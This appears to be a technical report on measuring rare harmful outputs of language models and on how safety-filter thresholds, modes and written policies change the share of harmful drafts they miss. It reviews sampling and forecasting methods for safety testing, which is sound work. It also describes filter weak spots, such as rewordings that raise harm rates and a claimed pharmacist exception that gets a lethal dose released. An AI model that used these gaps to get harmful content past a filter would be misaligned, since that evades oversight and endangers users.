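Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one reply but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000.

Some requests may be in the last column only because the judge raised false alarms, since a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate on that model's replies was at most about 1 in 50,000, but the rate may have been higher for models that refuse less plainly. The experiment used no filter, so it does not show how many of these replies a filter would have stopped.

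### Importance sampling

Those 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests add up to more than three million replies per model. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing replies from a proposal model, which is a version of the original made more likely to produce harm. The tester then corrects for the alteration by giving each reply a weight:

estimated rate = (1 ÷ k) × sum of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × h(x) over k replies

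Here p(x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly the reply x, and q(x) is the probability that the proposal model would. The tester can calculate both by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. To estimate delivered harm, the tester sets h(x) to 1 only if the reply is harmful and the filter allows it.

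In a simplified example, the health service's model can answer a question about a child's medicine in just three ways.

| Reply | Original model | Proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in a sentence | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| Wrong dose in a table | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| Safe answer | 0.9999 | 0.80 | Not needed |

Of 500 replies from the proposal model, about 80 will contain a wrong dose in a sentence and 20 will contain one in a table. The estimated rate of harmful drafts is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. If the filter catches the sentences but misses the tables, only the 20 tables count, and the estimated rate of delivered harm is 20 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

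The estimate for harmful drafts has a standard error of about 9% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million replies to be as precise, and 500 ordinary replies would probably contain no wrong dose.

Savings are smaller in practice, because no real proposal model raises the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and estimated rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also tested 20 innocent but leading questions for each of two faults, invented facts and flattery. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for the rarer fault. This matters to the health service because most of the wrong doses its users receive will come in reply to innocent questions.

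The accuracy benchmark was itself a sample of 10,000 replies, which contains only one harmful reply on average when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The comparison with this benchmark also left out the prompts for which ordinary sampling had found no harm. Some of the other estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the experiment does not confirm figures that small.

### When the proposal model misses a kind of failure

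The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful reply that the original can, but a single run may be badly wrong. Suppose another proposal model also gives a wrong dose 20% of the time, but puts it in a sentence with probability 0.199 and in a table with probability 0.001. About 61% of runs of 500 replies will contain no table. In those runs, the tester will estimate delivered harm at zero, because the filter catches every wrong dose in the sample. If a run contains one table, that reply's weight is 0.02 and the estimate is 4 in 100,000, twice the true rate.

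Testers often look for problems by checking whether a few replies have much larger weights than the rest. That check would not help in the runs without a table, where every harmful reply has the same weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note more generally that the observed weights cannot guarantee that a test covers failures that have not appeared. The danger of missing such failures is greater with a filter, because a proposal model may mostly produce blatant harm, which a filter is best at catching. Testers should therefore choose the proposal model by how often it produces harm that the filter allows.

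To build and adjust their proposal model, Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure, which are hard to find when the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by improving the proposal model in rounds. They guide each round with a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, and use a penalty to limit how far the proposal model departs from the original.

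The researchers tested the method mainly on a simple event, the appearance of a chosen token in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. This event is unrelated to safety, but its true probability can be calculated accurately, so they could check estimates down to about 1 in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, the method needed over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, even counting the computing used to train the proposal model. With 128 replies per estimate, 95% of estimates for events in this range and rarer ones were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

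The method's advantage shrinks or disappears for harder or more common events. When three chosen words had to appear in any order, it reduced computing by a factor of about eleven at most. For one such event, with a probability of 0.66%, it needed about 150 times as much computing as ordinary sampling.

The test closest to a content filter estimated how often a model's text would score above 0.999 on a simple profanity classifier. Excluding training, 64 replies from GPT-2 Small were enough to get within a factor of ten in 95% of repeated estimates, compared with 34,858 replies under ordinary sampling. But a filter's misses are harmful drafts that score below its threshold. Applying the method to them would require a signal that rises as a draft becomes both more harmful and more likely to pass, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

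### From tested prompts to a whole deployment

A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate of harm when the same question is worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target models, and found that rewording could change the estimated rate of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about 1 in a million to 19% for the worst rewording. The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to overstate the true rate, but ordinary sampling of replies to the worst rewordings did produce harmful ones quickly, as the estimates predicted.

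If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, and all but the worst had a rate of 1 in a million, the average rate would be about 0.7%. Nearly all of that would come from the worst wording, which a tester would miss by trying only the original.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. For each test prompt they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that one reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

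score = −log(−log p)

The method fits a straight line between each of the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the expected score of the worst prompt in a much larger set. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the worst prompt's log(1/p) by the same factor.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts and, on the line, the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60, for the worst in 100,000.

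Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

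Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which takes little compute but leaves out all other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already lie where the curve has become a straight line. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the evaluation. They expect the line to continue beyond that, but have not checked. The forecast has no confidence level, so it cannot serve as a statistical certificate.

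For the health service, the total number of severe replies in a month matters more than the worst prompt. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of many prompts receives one reply. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The service tolerates one severe reply a month, but with an error that large, the true number could be 20 when the forecast is one. The operator could therefore use such a forecast as a warning of a problem, but not as proof that the service is within its limit.

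Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their own estimates of the rate of harm, and used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close. But the split was random, so most requests had rewordings on both sides, and the test does not show how well the method would work for requests on new subjects.

Adding a filter can change which prompts belong in the fit. If the filter catches nearly all the harm from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, the greatest risk may come from prompts that lead to harm less often but in a form the filter misses. The tester should therefore calculate each prompt's probability of delivered harm before choosing the ten highest.

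### Guaranteed lower bounds

Nazeri and colleagues criticise both approaches for giving estimates without guarantees. Their method produces a lower bound on the harm rate for one prompt that does not depend on chance. They treat all possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. The method searches the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm and adds the probability of each branch the judge labels harmful to a running total. Since the total leaves out only harm that the search has not found, it can never exceed the true rate, though a poor search may leave it far below.

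In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling with that budget found no harmful output and gave a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.2% on the harm rate. The tree search gave a lower bound of 4.25 in 10 million. This disproves any claim that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, but it doesn't support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the true rate could be 4%. Phi-4 received a lower bound of zero at a low temperature, which shows only that the search found no harmful output.

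The same reasoning gives a guaranteed upper bound if the tester adds up the probabilities of harmless replies and subtracts the sum from 1. If one stock refusal has a probability of 90%, at most 10% of replies can be harmful. But to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester would have to find harmless replies that make up more than 99.99% of the total probability, which is usually spread over far too many different texts.

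The guarantee also depends on the judge, which in this experiment counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. One such reply named the explosive itself as an ingredient, and a refusal that mentioned a listed term would also have counted. Some of the bounds are too small to matter in practice. The highest for Phi-4 was about 1 in 33 trillion, which proves that the harm rate is above zero but does not justify withholding the model.

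Nazeri and colleagues stop following a branch once it is harmful, because adding more text cannot make it harmless. But a filter that checks whole replies might allow the opening of a harmful reply and block the complete version. Applying the method to such a filter would require following each branch to its end and adding its probability only if the filter allows the finished reply.

### Estimating rare failures through an interface

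Many customers can only send the model prompts and read its replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only this access. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones.

One of their tests estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce a runaway reply of at least 20,000 tokens. They sent it 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth that drew the longest replies, which were all longer than 878 tokens. By making small random changes to those prompts and keeping the ones that still passed 878 tokens, they built up a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of its replies passed 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth in the next round passed 8,118. In the last set, about a third reached 20,000, so the estimate was

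0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000.

This took 3,700 prompts. That many ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such reply. In four comparisons on more common events, the average of five runs agreed with ordinary sampling, but Eshra and colleagues did not check the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

They studied only two failures, excessive length and repetition. Their prompts were 40-token strings generated with the help of a small language model, and switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold, so they warn against treating the estimates as failure rates for real deployments.

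The provider's safety filter was active during the Claude test. It blocked 73% of the initial prompts and about 30% by the last round, so the estimate describes the model and its filter together. Customers want to test this combination, but the result could change if the provider altered only the filter.

Using RareTrap for harmful content would require a score that rises gradually with harm. A yes-or-no verdict has no intermediate steps, and a scale with a few levels produces many ties, which Eshra and colleagues say can bias the estimate. The filter's own score would be a poor choice because raising it would steer the search towards drafts the filter blocks.

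| Method | What the tester needs | Can a customer without the model's weights use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Replies | Yes |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Each prompt's failure rate | Yes, by repeated sampling |
| RareTrap | Replies and a graded score | Yes, but untested on harmful content |
| Importance sampling, including the iterative version | The model's weights | No |
| Guaranteed lower bound | Token probabilities and the model's internal activations | Not as published |

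Nazeri and colleagues use the internal activations only to guide the search. A customer without access to them could still compute a valid lower bound by adding up the probabilities of the different harmful replies it has collected, if the interface reports the probability of every token. The bound would usually be tiny, because any exact wording of a long reply is very improbable.

Forecasting through an interface requires many replies. A test of 1,000 prompts with 100 replies each takes 100,000 replies, a tenth of the health service's monthly traffic, and could still leave too few prompts with a measurable failure rate. If a prompt leads to a harmful draft 10% of the time and the filter misses 5% of those drafts, the service delivers a harmful reply 0.5% of the time, and a test of 100 replies would have about a 61% chance of finding none. A provider that has the model's weights could instead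 run importance sampling on the customer's configuration. It would need prompts that represent the customer's traffic, which for a health service contain users' medical details.

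## How customer settings change the miss rate

If the operator of the health service changes a setting after a test, the miss rate may change slightly or substantially, depending on the kind of setting. If the operator changes a threshold, a tester who kept the filter's scores can calculate the new rate without rerunning the filter. If the operator changes a written policy, the filter has to judge every draft again. Several recent tests suggest that filters follow such policies only loosely.

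### Moving a threshold

Raising a classifier's score threshold releases every draft that scores between the old threshold and the new one, whether harmful or harmless. This can only raise the miss rate and lower the over-block rate, by amounts that depend on how many harmful and harmless drafts score in that range.

The health service's filter might behave as follows in a month with 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless drafts.

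| Threshold | Harmful drafts allowed | Harmless drafts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 (2%) | 29,970 (3%) |
| 0.5 | 50 (5%) | 9,990 (1%) |
| 0.7 | 200 (20%) | 2,997 (0.3%) |

Plotting the two rates against each other for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the trade-off between them changes along it. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 releases 19,980 harmless drafts and 30 harmful ones, or 666 harmless drafts for each harmful one. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 releases only about 47 harmless drafts for each harmful one. The operator should go from 0.5 to 0.7 only if it considers one more harmful reply less bad than 47 wrongly withheld answers. That may be true of poor diet advice but hardly of lethal doses, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each category.

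Changing the threshold cannot correct a filter that scores a harmless prompt as more harmful than a dangerous one. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for any judgement a developer specifies, as a filter on prompts. Jev gave a 0.88 probability of harm to a question about choking an opponent in judo and 0.47 to one about how to snipe a local politician. Any threshold low enough to block the sniping question also blocks the judo question.

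The experiment put Jev in front of a small language model and used 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest and 250 safe XSTest prompts that sound dangerous. The same change of threshold had very different effects on the two harmful sets.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.765 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench prompts answered | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | 7.5% | 14.5% |
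| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 10.8% | 4.0% |

The AdvBench figure at 0.765 comes from subtracting the XSTest answers from the pooled total, which leaves 4 prompts. Jev gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so few of them fell between the two thresholds. The unsafe XSTest prompts averaged 0.87, and more of them fell in that range. An operator who had tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that relaxing the filter barely raised the miss rate.

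The answer rates can be lower than the miss rates, because the language model itself refuses some of the unsafe prompts that the filter lets through. At the 0.50 threshold, Jev let through 19 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, a miss rate of 9.5%, and the model refused 4 of those. Some answers are also harmless. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe. The refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary service would see, because the safe prompts in XSTest are designed to be mistaken for unsafe ones.

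Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a more elaborate design, in which prompts that scored between 0.30 and 0.90 went to the language model and Jev then checked the draft. This design refused 4.0% of the safe prompts and answered 18.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. A single threshold of 0.765 did better, answering 14.5% of the unsafe prompts at the same refusal rate. Retuning all three thresholds in the elaborate design lowered its share to 12.5%, but its advantage over the single threshold did not reappear on prompts the researchers had set aside. An operator unhappy with a filter might therefore try a different threshold before adding a second check.

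The researchers got all these results by scoring each prompt and draft once, then using the stored scores and replies to calculate what each combination of thresholds would have done. A customer whose filter reports scores or levels can do the same with labelled drafts from its own traffic, as long as the sample includes drafts the current settings block. But a threshold tends to look better on the data used to choose it. When the researchers chose a threshold that refused at most 10% of safe prompts in one part of their data, it refused 14.0% of those in the rest. The rest had only about 100 safe prompts, so the gap could be chance, but the operator still needs a fresh sample to claim a rate for the chosen threshold.

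### How one switch affects different subjects

Some filters offer a choice of modes instead of a numerical threshold. Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba, marks some content as controversial, which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode treats as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports F1 scores for both modes alongside those of its own filter. Switching the largest version of Qwen3Guard from strict to loose raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on the Aegis dataset. The average over six English datasets changed little, from 83.9 to 84.3.

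Loose mode cannot catch anything that strict mode misses, so the gain on ToxicChat must come from fewer over-blocks. F1 combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show which one changed. All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, one of the six sets, are harmful, so its F1 scores depend only on misses. Its scores of 99.5 in strict mode and 97.4 in loose mode correspond to 1 miss and 5 misses. These counts are small, but an operator relying on the average F1 would have concluded that the switch made no difference.

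*Poly-Guard* gives a larger comparison, broken down by subject. It tests 19 filters, including a defensive and a permissive version of Aegis, an NVIDIA filter with the same name as the test set. The share of harmful items each version missed is one minus its reported recall.

| Domain | Defensive version | Permissive version | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (GDPR) | 18.4% | 54.3% | 35.9 |
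| Finance | 39.1% | 68.0% | 28.9 |
| Law | 63.8% | 84.5% | 20.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 19.2% | 35.9% | 16.7 |
| EU AI Act | 37.6% | 51.4% | 13.8 |

A bank that chose between the versions based on the cybersecurity results would greatly underestimate the effect on its own subject.

The commercial filters in the study differed even more. In finance, Amazon's Bedrock filter missed 47.0% of the harmful items, OpenAI's newer moderation service missed 90.9%, and Microsoft's filter missed all of them. In law, the three missed 66.9%, 95.2% and 99.7%. The best filter for finance, a small open model from IBM called Granite Guardian, missed 14.0% in finance and 25.7% in law. However, the finance items concern fraud, insider trading and money laundering, which none of Microsoft's four main categories covers. A stricter threshold for violence or hate would hardly help, so the operator of a financial service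 would have to add a category or a rule.

Enkrypt AI, which sells its own filter, published another comparison, *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares Enkrypt's filter with those of Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Guardrails AI on five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts. Microsoft's filter scored a perfect F1 on three of the harmless sets but only 0.010 on SAGE, a set of harmful requests. Amazon's scored 0.922 on SAGE but 0.112 on a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT prompts. Enkrypt's scored at least 0.84 on every attack set and 0.86 on every harmless one.

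These results need some discounting because Enkrypt, which makes one of the filters tested, created SAGE and compiled two of the other four attack sets. The paper also gives only one score per filter and test set, so a buyer cannot tell how a change of settings would affect performance. Microsoft's filter looks lenient and Amazon's strict, but the order might have been different with other thresholds or optional detectors.

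Kumar and colleagues use "residual risk" to mean the miss rate alone, without the base rate or the severity of the harm. They conclude that any attempt to reduce it must make the system slower or less useful. This is true of changing the threshold on one filter, but their own data show that it isn't always true of switching filters. Enkrypt's filter beat that of Guardrails AI on all ten sets and was also faster. An operator who finds no acceptable setting on one filter can look for another with a better trade-off.

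### Switching off a category or allowing a term

Published measurements of these two changes are hard to find, but their effect is easy to calculate from a log that records why the filter blocked each draft. Suppose the health service switches off the sexual-content category because it keeps blocking advice about contraception. In a typical month, that category flags 60 of the 1,000 harmful drafts, and other categories also flag 40 of those 60. The other 20 now get through, so misses rise from 50 to 70 and the miss rate rises from 5% to 7%.

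The operator could argue that it has decided to permit this content, so the 20 drafts no longer count as harmful. That would leave 980 harmful drafts and 50 misses, a miss rate of 5.1%. Both figures describe the same filter and the same traffic. An assessor should therefore ask for a definition of harm written independently of the settings. Otherwise, an operator could keep its reported miss rate low by redefining whatever its filter lets through as harmless.

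An allow-list can raise the miss rate more than a customer might expect. Suppose the application skips the filter for any draft that contains the word "overdose", so that users can get first-aid advice. If 100 of the 1,000 harmful drafts contain the word and the filter used to catch 95 of them, all 95 now reach users. Total misses rise from 50 to 145, which raises the miss rate from 5% to 14.5%. The application could instead keep the filter on and raise the threshold for drafts that contain the word. If this raised the miss rate among those 100 drafts to 20%, only 15 more would get through, and the total miss rate would be 6.5%.

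These calculations assume that each category works separately. That is reasonable for a scored classifier, but a language model processes all its rules together. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether such a filter's verdict changes when a rule is removed. The researchers took content that broke a written policy, deleted only the rules it broke, and ran the filter again. The policy now permitted the content, so the verdict should have changed to "safe". It did in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and in 82% when that model reasoned step by step before answering. For DynaGuard-8B, a filter built to follow customers' rules, the verdict changed in 36% of cases.

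The failures in this probe are over-blocks, because the filter kept blocking something the customer had allowed. A health service that deletes a rule to stop wrongful blocks may find that many of them continue. The result is only an indirect warning about the miss rate. If a filter's verdict depends partly on a built-in standard of harm, the filter may also miss violations of an unusual rule against something most people consider harmless, but the probe did not test that.

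Li and colleagues also removed the whole policy. All three systems then classified nearly everything as safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. The systems seem to need some list of rules before they flag much, but they don't always seem to check which rules are on it. If an operator's policy file failed to load, the filter would keep returning verdicts while missing almost everything it should flag.

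### Replacing the policy text

Rewriting a policy can change the results even if its categories stay the same. Kumar and colleagues gave several language models a short policy that named ten kinds of violation, then a longer one that defined each kind and gave examples. On WildJailbreak, a public set of attacks, the longer policy raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.819 to 0.909 and Mistral Large's from 0.782 to 0.929. But on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it lowered GPT-4o's score by about one point and Mistral Large's by about seven.

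The order of the rules also affects the verdicts, although it should not. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, verdicts on the same content agreed between 66% and 89% of the time on average, depending on the model. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while that of another filter, GuardReasoner-3B, rose from 60.7% to 67.1%. A customer who changes only the order of its rules should therefore test again.

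Customers' policies usually contain several rules, and some rules modify others. The FlexBench benchmark tests filters under enforcement from loose to strict, but it uses fixed categories of harm and does not cover such policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) does, using 1,000 conversations from ten domains, including privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the filter has to list every rule the conversation breaks.

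At the lowest level, L0, each rule stands alone. For example, a health service might forbid replies that state a lethal dose. The policy also contains distractors, which are rules on the same topic that the conversation does not break. L1 adds exceptions and conditions. An exception might waive the lethal dose rule for a pharmacist, and a condition might require the reply to ask for the patient's weight if the patient is a child. L2 keeps this structure but rewrites the policy in invented terms, which the policy defines, so that a model cannot rely on familiar ideas of what is harmful.

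The table gives the share of cases in which two OpenAI models listed exactly the right rules. One is GPT-5.5, a general model that had the best overall results on a more lenient score. The other is the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Level | Rules per policy | Broken rules per case | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| L1 | 28.7 | 6.3 | 35.3% | 2.0% |
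| L2 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 at L0 and L2, with 58.1% and 13.7%, and worse at L1, with 30.4%.

An exact-match rate of 54.0% does not mean that GPT-5.5 would miss 46% of harmful drafts. A filter blocks a draft if it finds any broken rule. If a draft breaks five rules and the filter names four of them, or names all five and wrongly adds a sixth, the answer is inexact but the filter still blocks the draft. It misses the draft only if it names no rule at all. Exact matching is also a severe standard for long lists. A filter that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96.2% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right in

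0.962¹⁶ = 0.54, or 54% of cases.

Such a filter could still miss often when a draft breaks only one rule. If it overlooked each broken rule 10% of the time, independently, it would miss a draft that breaks five rules only once in 100,000 cases. But a reply from the health service that gives a wrong dose may break a single rule, and the filter would miss it one time in ten. SafePyramid's cases break between five and seven rules on average, so its scores cannot be converted into a miss rate for a service whose harmful drafts typically break one.

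The full list of broken rules still matters when different rules call for different responses. The health service might withhold a reply that breaks its diet rule, but send an emergency number in place of one that breaks its overdose rule. If a reply breaks both and the filter reports only the diet rule, the user won't receive the emergency number.

A customer can learn more about misses from the kinds of error in SafePyramid than from the totals. At L0, GPT-5.5 sometimes reacted to a word regardless of who had said it or whether the speaker had rejected the idea. At L1, most models made more mistakes on exceptions than on any other kind of rule. They often applied an exception wrongly because a phrase sounded like it. On the health service, a user who mentions a pharmacist friend might then receive the lethal dose, because the filter has wrongly waived the only rule that forbids it. Tests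 of a policy with exceptions should therefore include many drafts that almost qualify for one.

Asking about one rule at a time can help. When each rule was given with its relevant context, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b rose from 2.0% to 42.3% at L1, but reached only 8.0% at L2. GPT-5.5 rose from 35.3% to 51.5% at L1 but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% at L0. FlexGuard, the filter that accompanies FlexBench, scored 26.7%, 6.2% and 1.4% at the three levels under this easier procedure. Checking rules separately takes more work, because a policy of 29 rules needs 29 judgements per draft and someone has to work out in advance which exceptions apply to which rule.

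Two features of the benchmark make the results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues left out cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of cases for GPT-5.5. A live filter must handle these cases, and if the application treats a refusal to judge as permission, every harmful draft among them is a miss. The correct answers also came mostly from a vote among language models. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time, but errors in only 4% of the individual rule labels would limit even a perfect filter to a score of about 52% at L0.

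### The same content under different policies

A filter can score well on a fixed policy only because the policy matches what the filter learned in training. A tester can check whether the filter uses the policy by keeping the content the same and changing the rules so that the right answer changes. Researchers have done this mainly with images.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 images and 28 policies for settings such as family platforms, medical education and journalism. Almost every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a medical platform may allow nudity that a family platform must block. A model gets credit on the main score only when it handles the change of policy correctly for the same image. Existing specialised filters scored between 1.6 and 10.5 out of 100, and the best closed general model, Gemini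 3 Flash Preview, scored 50.6.

This weakness did not show up in ordinary scores such as F1. GuardReasoner-VL-7B, one of the specialised filters, had an F1 of 57.9 but a policy-shift score of only 10.5. A filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67 on a test where half the items are harmful, even though it would never respond to a change of policy.

The researchers' own 7B model, trained on matched pairs of policies, scored 72.1. Its accuracy was 86.3% on the kinds of policy it had seen in training and 69.9% on new ones, while people reached 88% and 90%. This training clearly helps, but a customer's policy will probably be new to the filter, so the 69.9% figure is more relevant.

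In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied five policies, from very permissive to very restrictive, to about 60 pairs of nearly identical images. The share of images that broke the policy ranged from 0% to 59%. Some models gave the same verdict almost regardless of the policy. GLM-4V-9B, a general model, blocked every image under the policy that allowed everything. Llama Guard allowed every image under that policy but missed 100% of violations under the most restrictive one.

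Most of the other results are harder to interpret as miss rates, because F1 depends on how many images break each policy. GLM-4V-9B scored 73.4 under the most restrictive policy, but a filter that blocked everything would have scored about 74. The policies at both extremes are also deliberately unusual. The strictest forbids pictures of kissing, a rule few real customers would set.

Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) extends the idea to conversations that may include images. The SingGuard team narrowed rules, widened them or added exemptions, and worked out the correct verdict anew after each change. Their filter was 74.2% accurate on such tests, compared with 64.7% for the general model they built it from. About a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong, and the accuracy figure does not show how many of those were misses.

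The operator can use the method from these experiments, although none of them estimates a text filter's miss rate on a customer's traffic. The health service could run the filter on 100 drafts about overdoses, once under its policy for the public and once under its policy for pharmacists. If the verdicts barely differ, the custom policy isn't having its intended effect, and the operator can find that out before estimating any rates.

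### Whether customisation is worth the risk

One reason to customise a filter is to reduce wrongful blocks. Kuamr and colleagues note that filters may flag medical and legal discussions because they share words with harmful ones. A general filter might block answers that a doctor needs about fatal doses or that a lawyer needs to prepare a murder defence. An operator that cannot adjust the filter may well switch it off. Different services also need different rules. In Wang and Li's examples, a financial institution cares most about leaked data and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing platform does not need a filter on political content.

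Customisation can also reduce misses. A general filter allows a wrong dose or an invitation to insider trading unless its instructions cover such content, and *Poly-Guard*'s results in finance suggest that this gap in coverage can be large. An auditor can also check a written rule directly, but can infer the boundaries of a trained category only from the filter's verdicts.

The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the argument for them. In the Jev experiment, wrongful refusals fell from 10.8% to 4.0%, but the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that got an answer nearly doubled. The studies of written policies found that filters often misapply exceptions, are affected by the order of the rules, or fail to respond to a change. None of them compared a customised filter with the standard one on the traffic of a working medical or legal service, which is the comparison an operator would most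 want.

Much of the risk depends on whether the customer's rule adds to or takes away from the provider's filter. Suppose the health service runs its own rule about doses and diets as a separate check, and the application withholds any draft that either check blocks. The application then still withholds everything the provider's filter catches. If 30 of the 50 monthly misses concern doses or diets and the new rule catches only half of them, misses fall from 50 to 35. However, the extra check also increases over-blocking. If the rule wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless drafts, it could withhold up to 999 more of them a month.

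An exemption, by contrast, can only release drafts, so its mistakes become misses, and the operator should test it on harmful drafts before using it. Replacing the provider's policy can raise or lower the miss rate. Adding a rule to a policy that a single language model reads as a whole can also do either, because the new text may change the model's verdicts on the old rules. Adding the rule as a separate check avoids that uncertainty, and the operator then has to test only the new rule and its over-blocks.

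It is unclear whether any provider publishes miss rates for each setting of its filter. F1 scores are available for Qwen3Guard's two modes, but the same score can result from many misses and few over-blocks or the reverse. A customer seeking evidence should ask the provider how many harmful drafts were tested and how many were missed at each setting, separately for each category and language. Without these figures, the customer can run the filter in label-only mode on a labelled sample of its own drafts and count how many harmful ones each available threshold would have missed.

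## Certifying many configurations at once

A provider with hundreds of customers cannot collect and label a new sample for every configuration. Microsoft's thresholds alone allow 6,561 combinations, and customers can write an unlimited number of their own rules. The provider could instead test many configurations on one set of labelled drafts and certify those that miss nothing, but the more configurations it tests, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck.

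Suppose it runs 30 configurations on 59 harmful drafts, and every one of them really misses 5%. Each has a 4.8% chance of a clean result. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one clean result would be

1 − (1 − 0.048)³⁰ = 0.77, or 77%.

The provider would then certify that configuration as missing fewer than 5%, and the customer could not tell that it was the luckiest of thirty. Similar configurations tend to miss the same drafts, which lowers the 77%, but the provider cannot know by how much.

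### When one test covers several settings

Some settings don't need their own test, because any draft that gets past a strict score threshold also gets past a more permissive one. On the same traffic, the strict setting therefore cannot have a higher miss rate, so an upper bound on the miss rate of the most permissive setting covers all the stricter ones. Microsoft's reply filter has 3⁴ = 81 combinations of thresholds for its four harm categories, and a test with all four set to High, the most permissive threshold, would cover the other 80. This conclusion comes from logic rather than measurement, and it holds only if the filter works as documented. A tester can look for violations by running a strict and a permissive setting on the same drafts and checking whether the permissive one ever blocks a draft that the strict one allows.

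The resulting bound may be too loose to help. The hypothetical filter in the previous section missed 2% of harmful drafts at a threshold of 0.3 and 20% at 0.7. A customer who uses 0.3 would learn little from a test at 0.7, which would probably give an upper bound above 20%.

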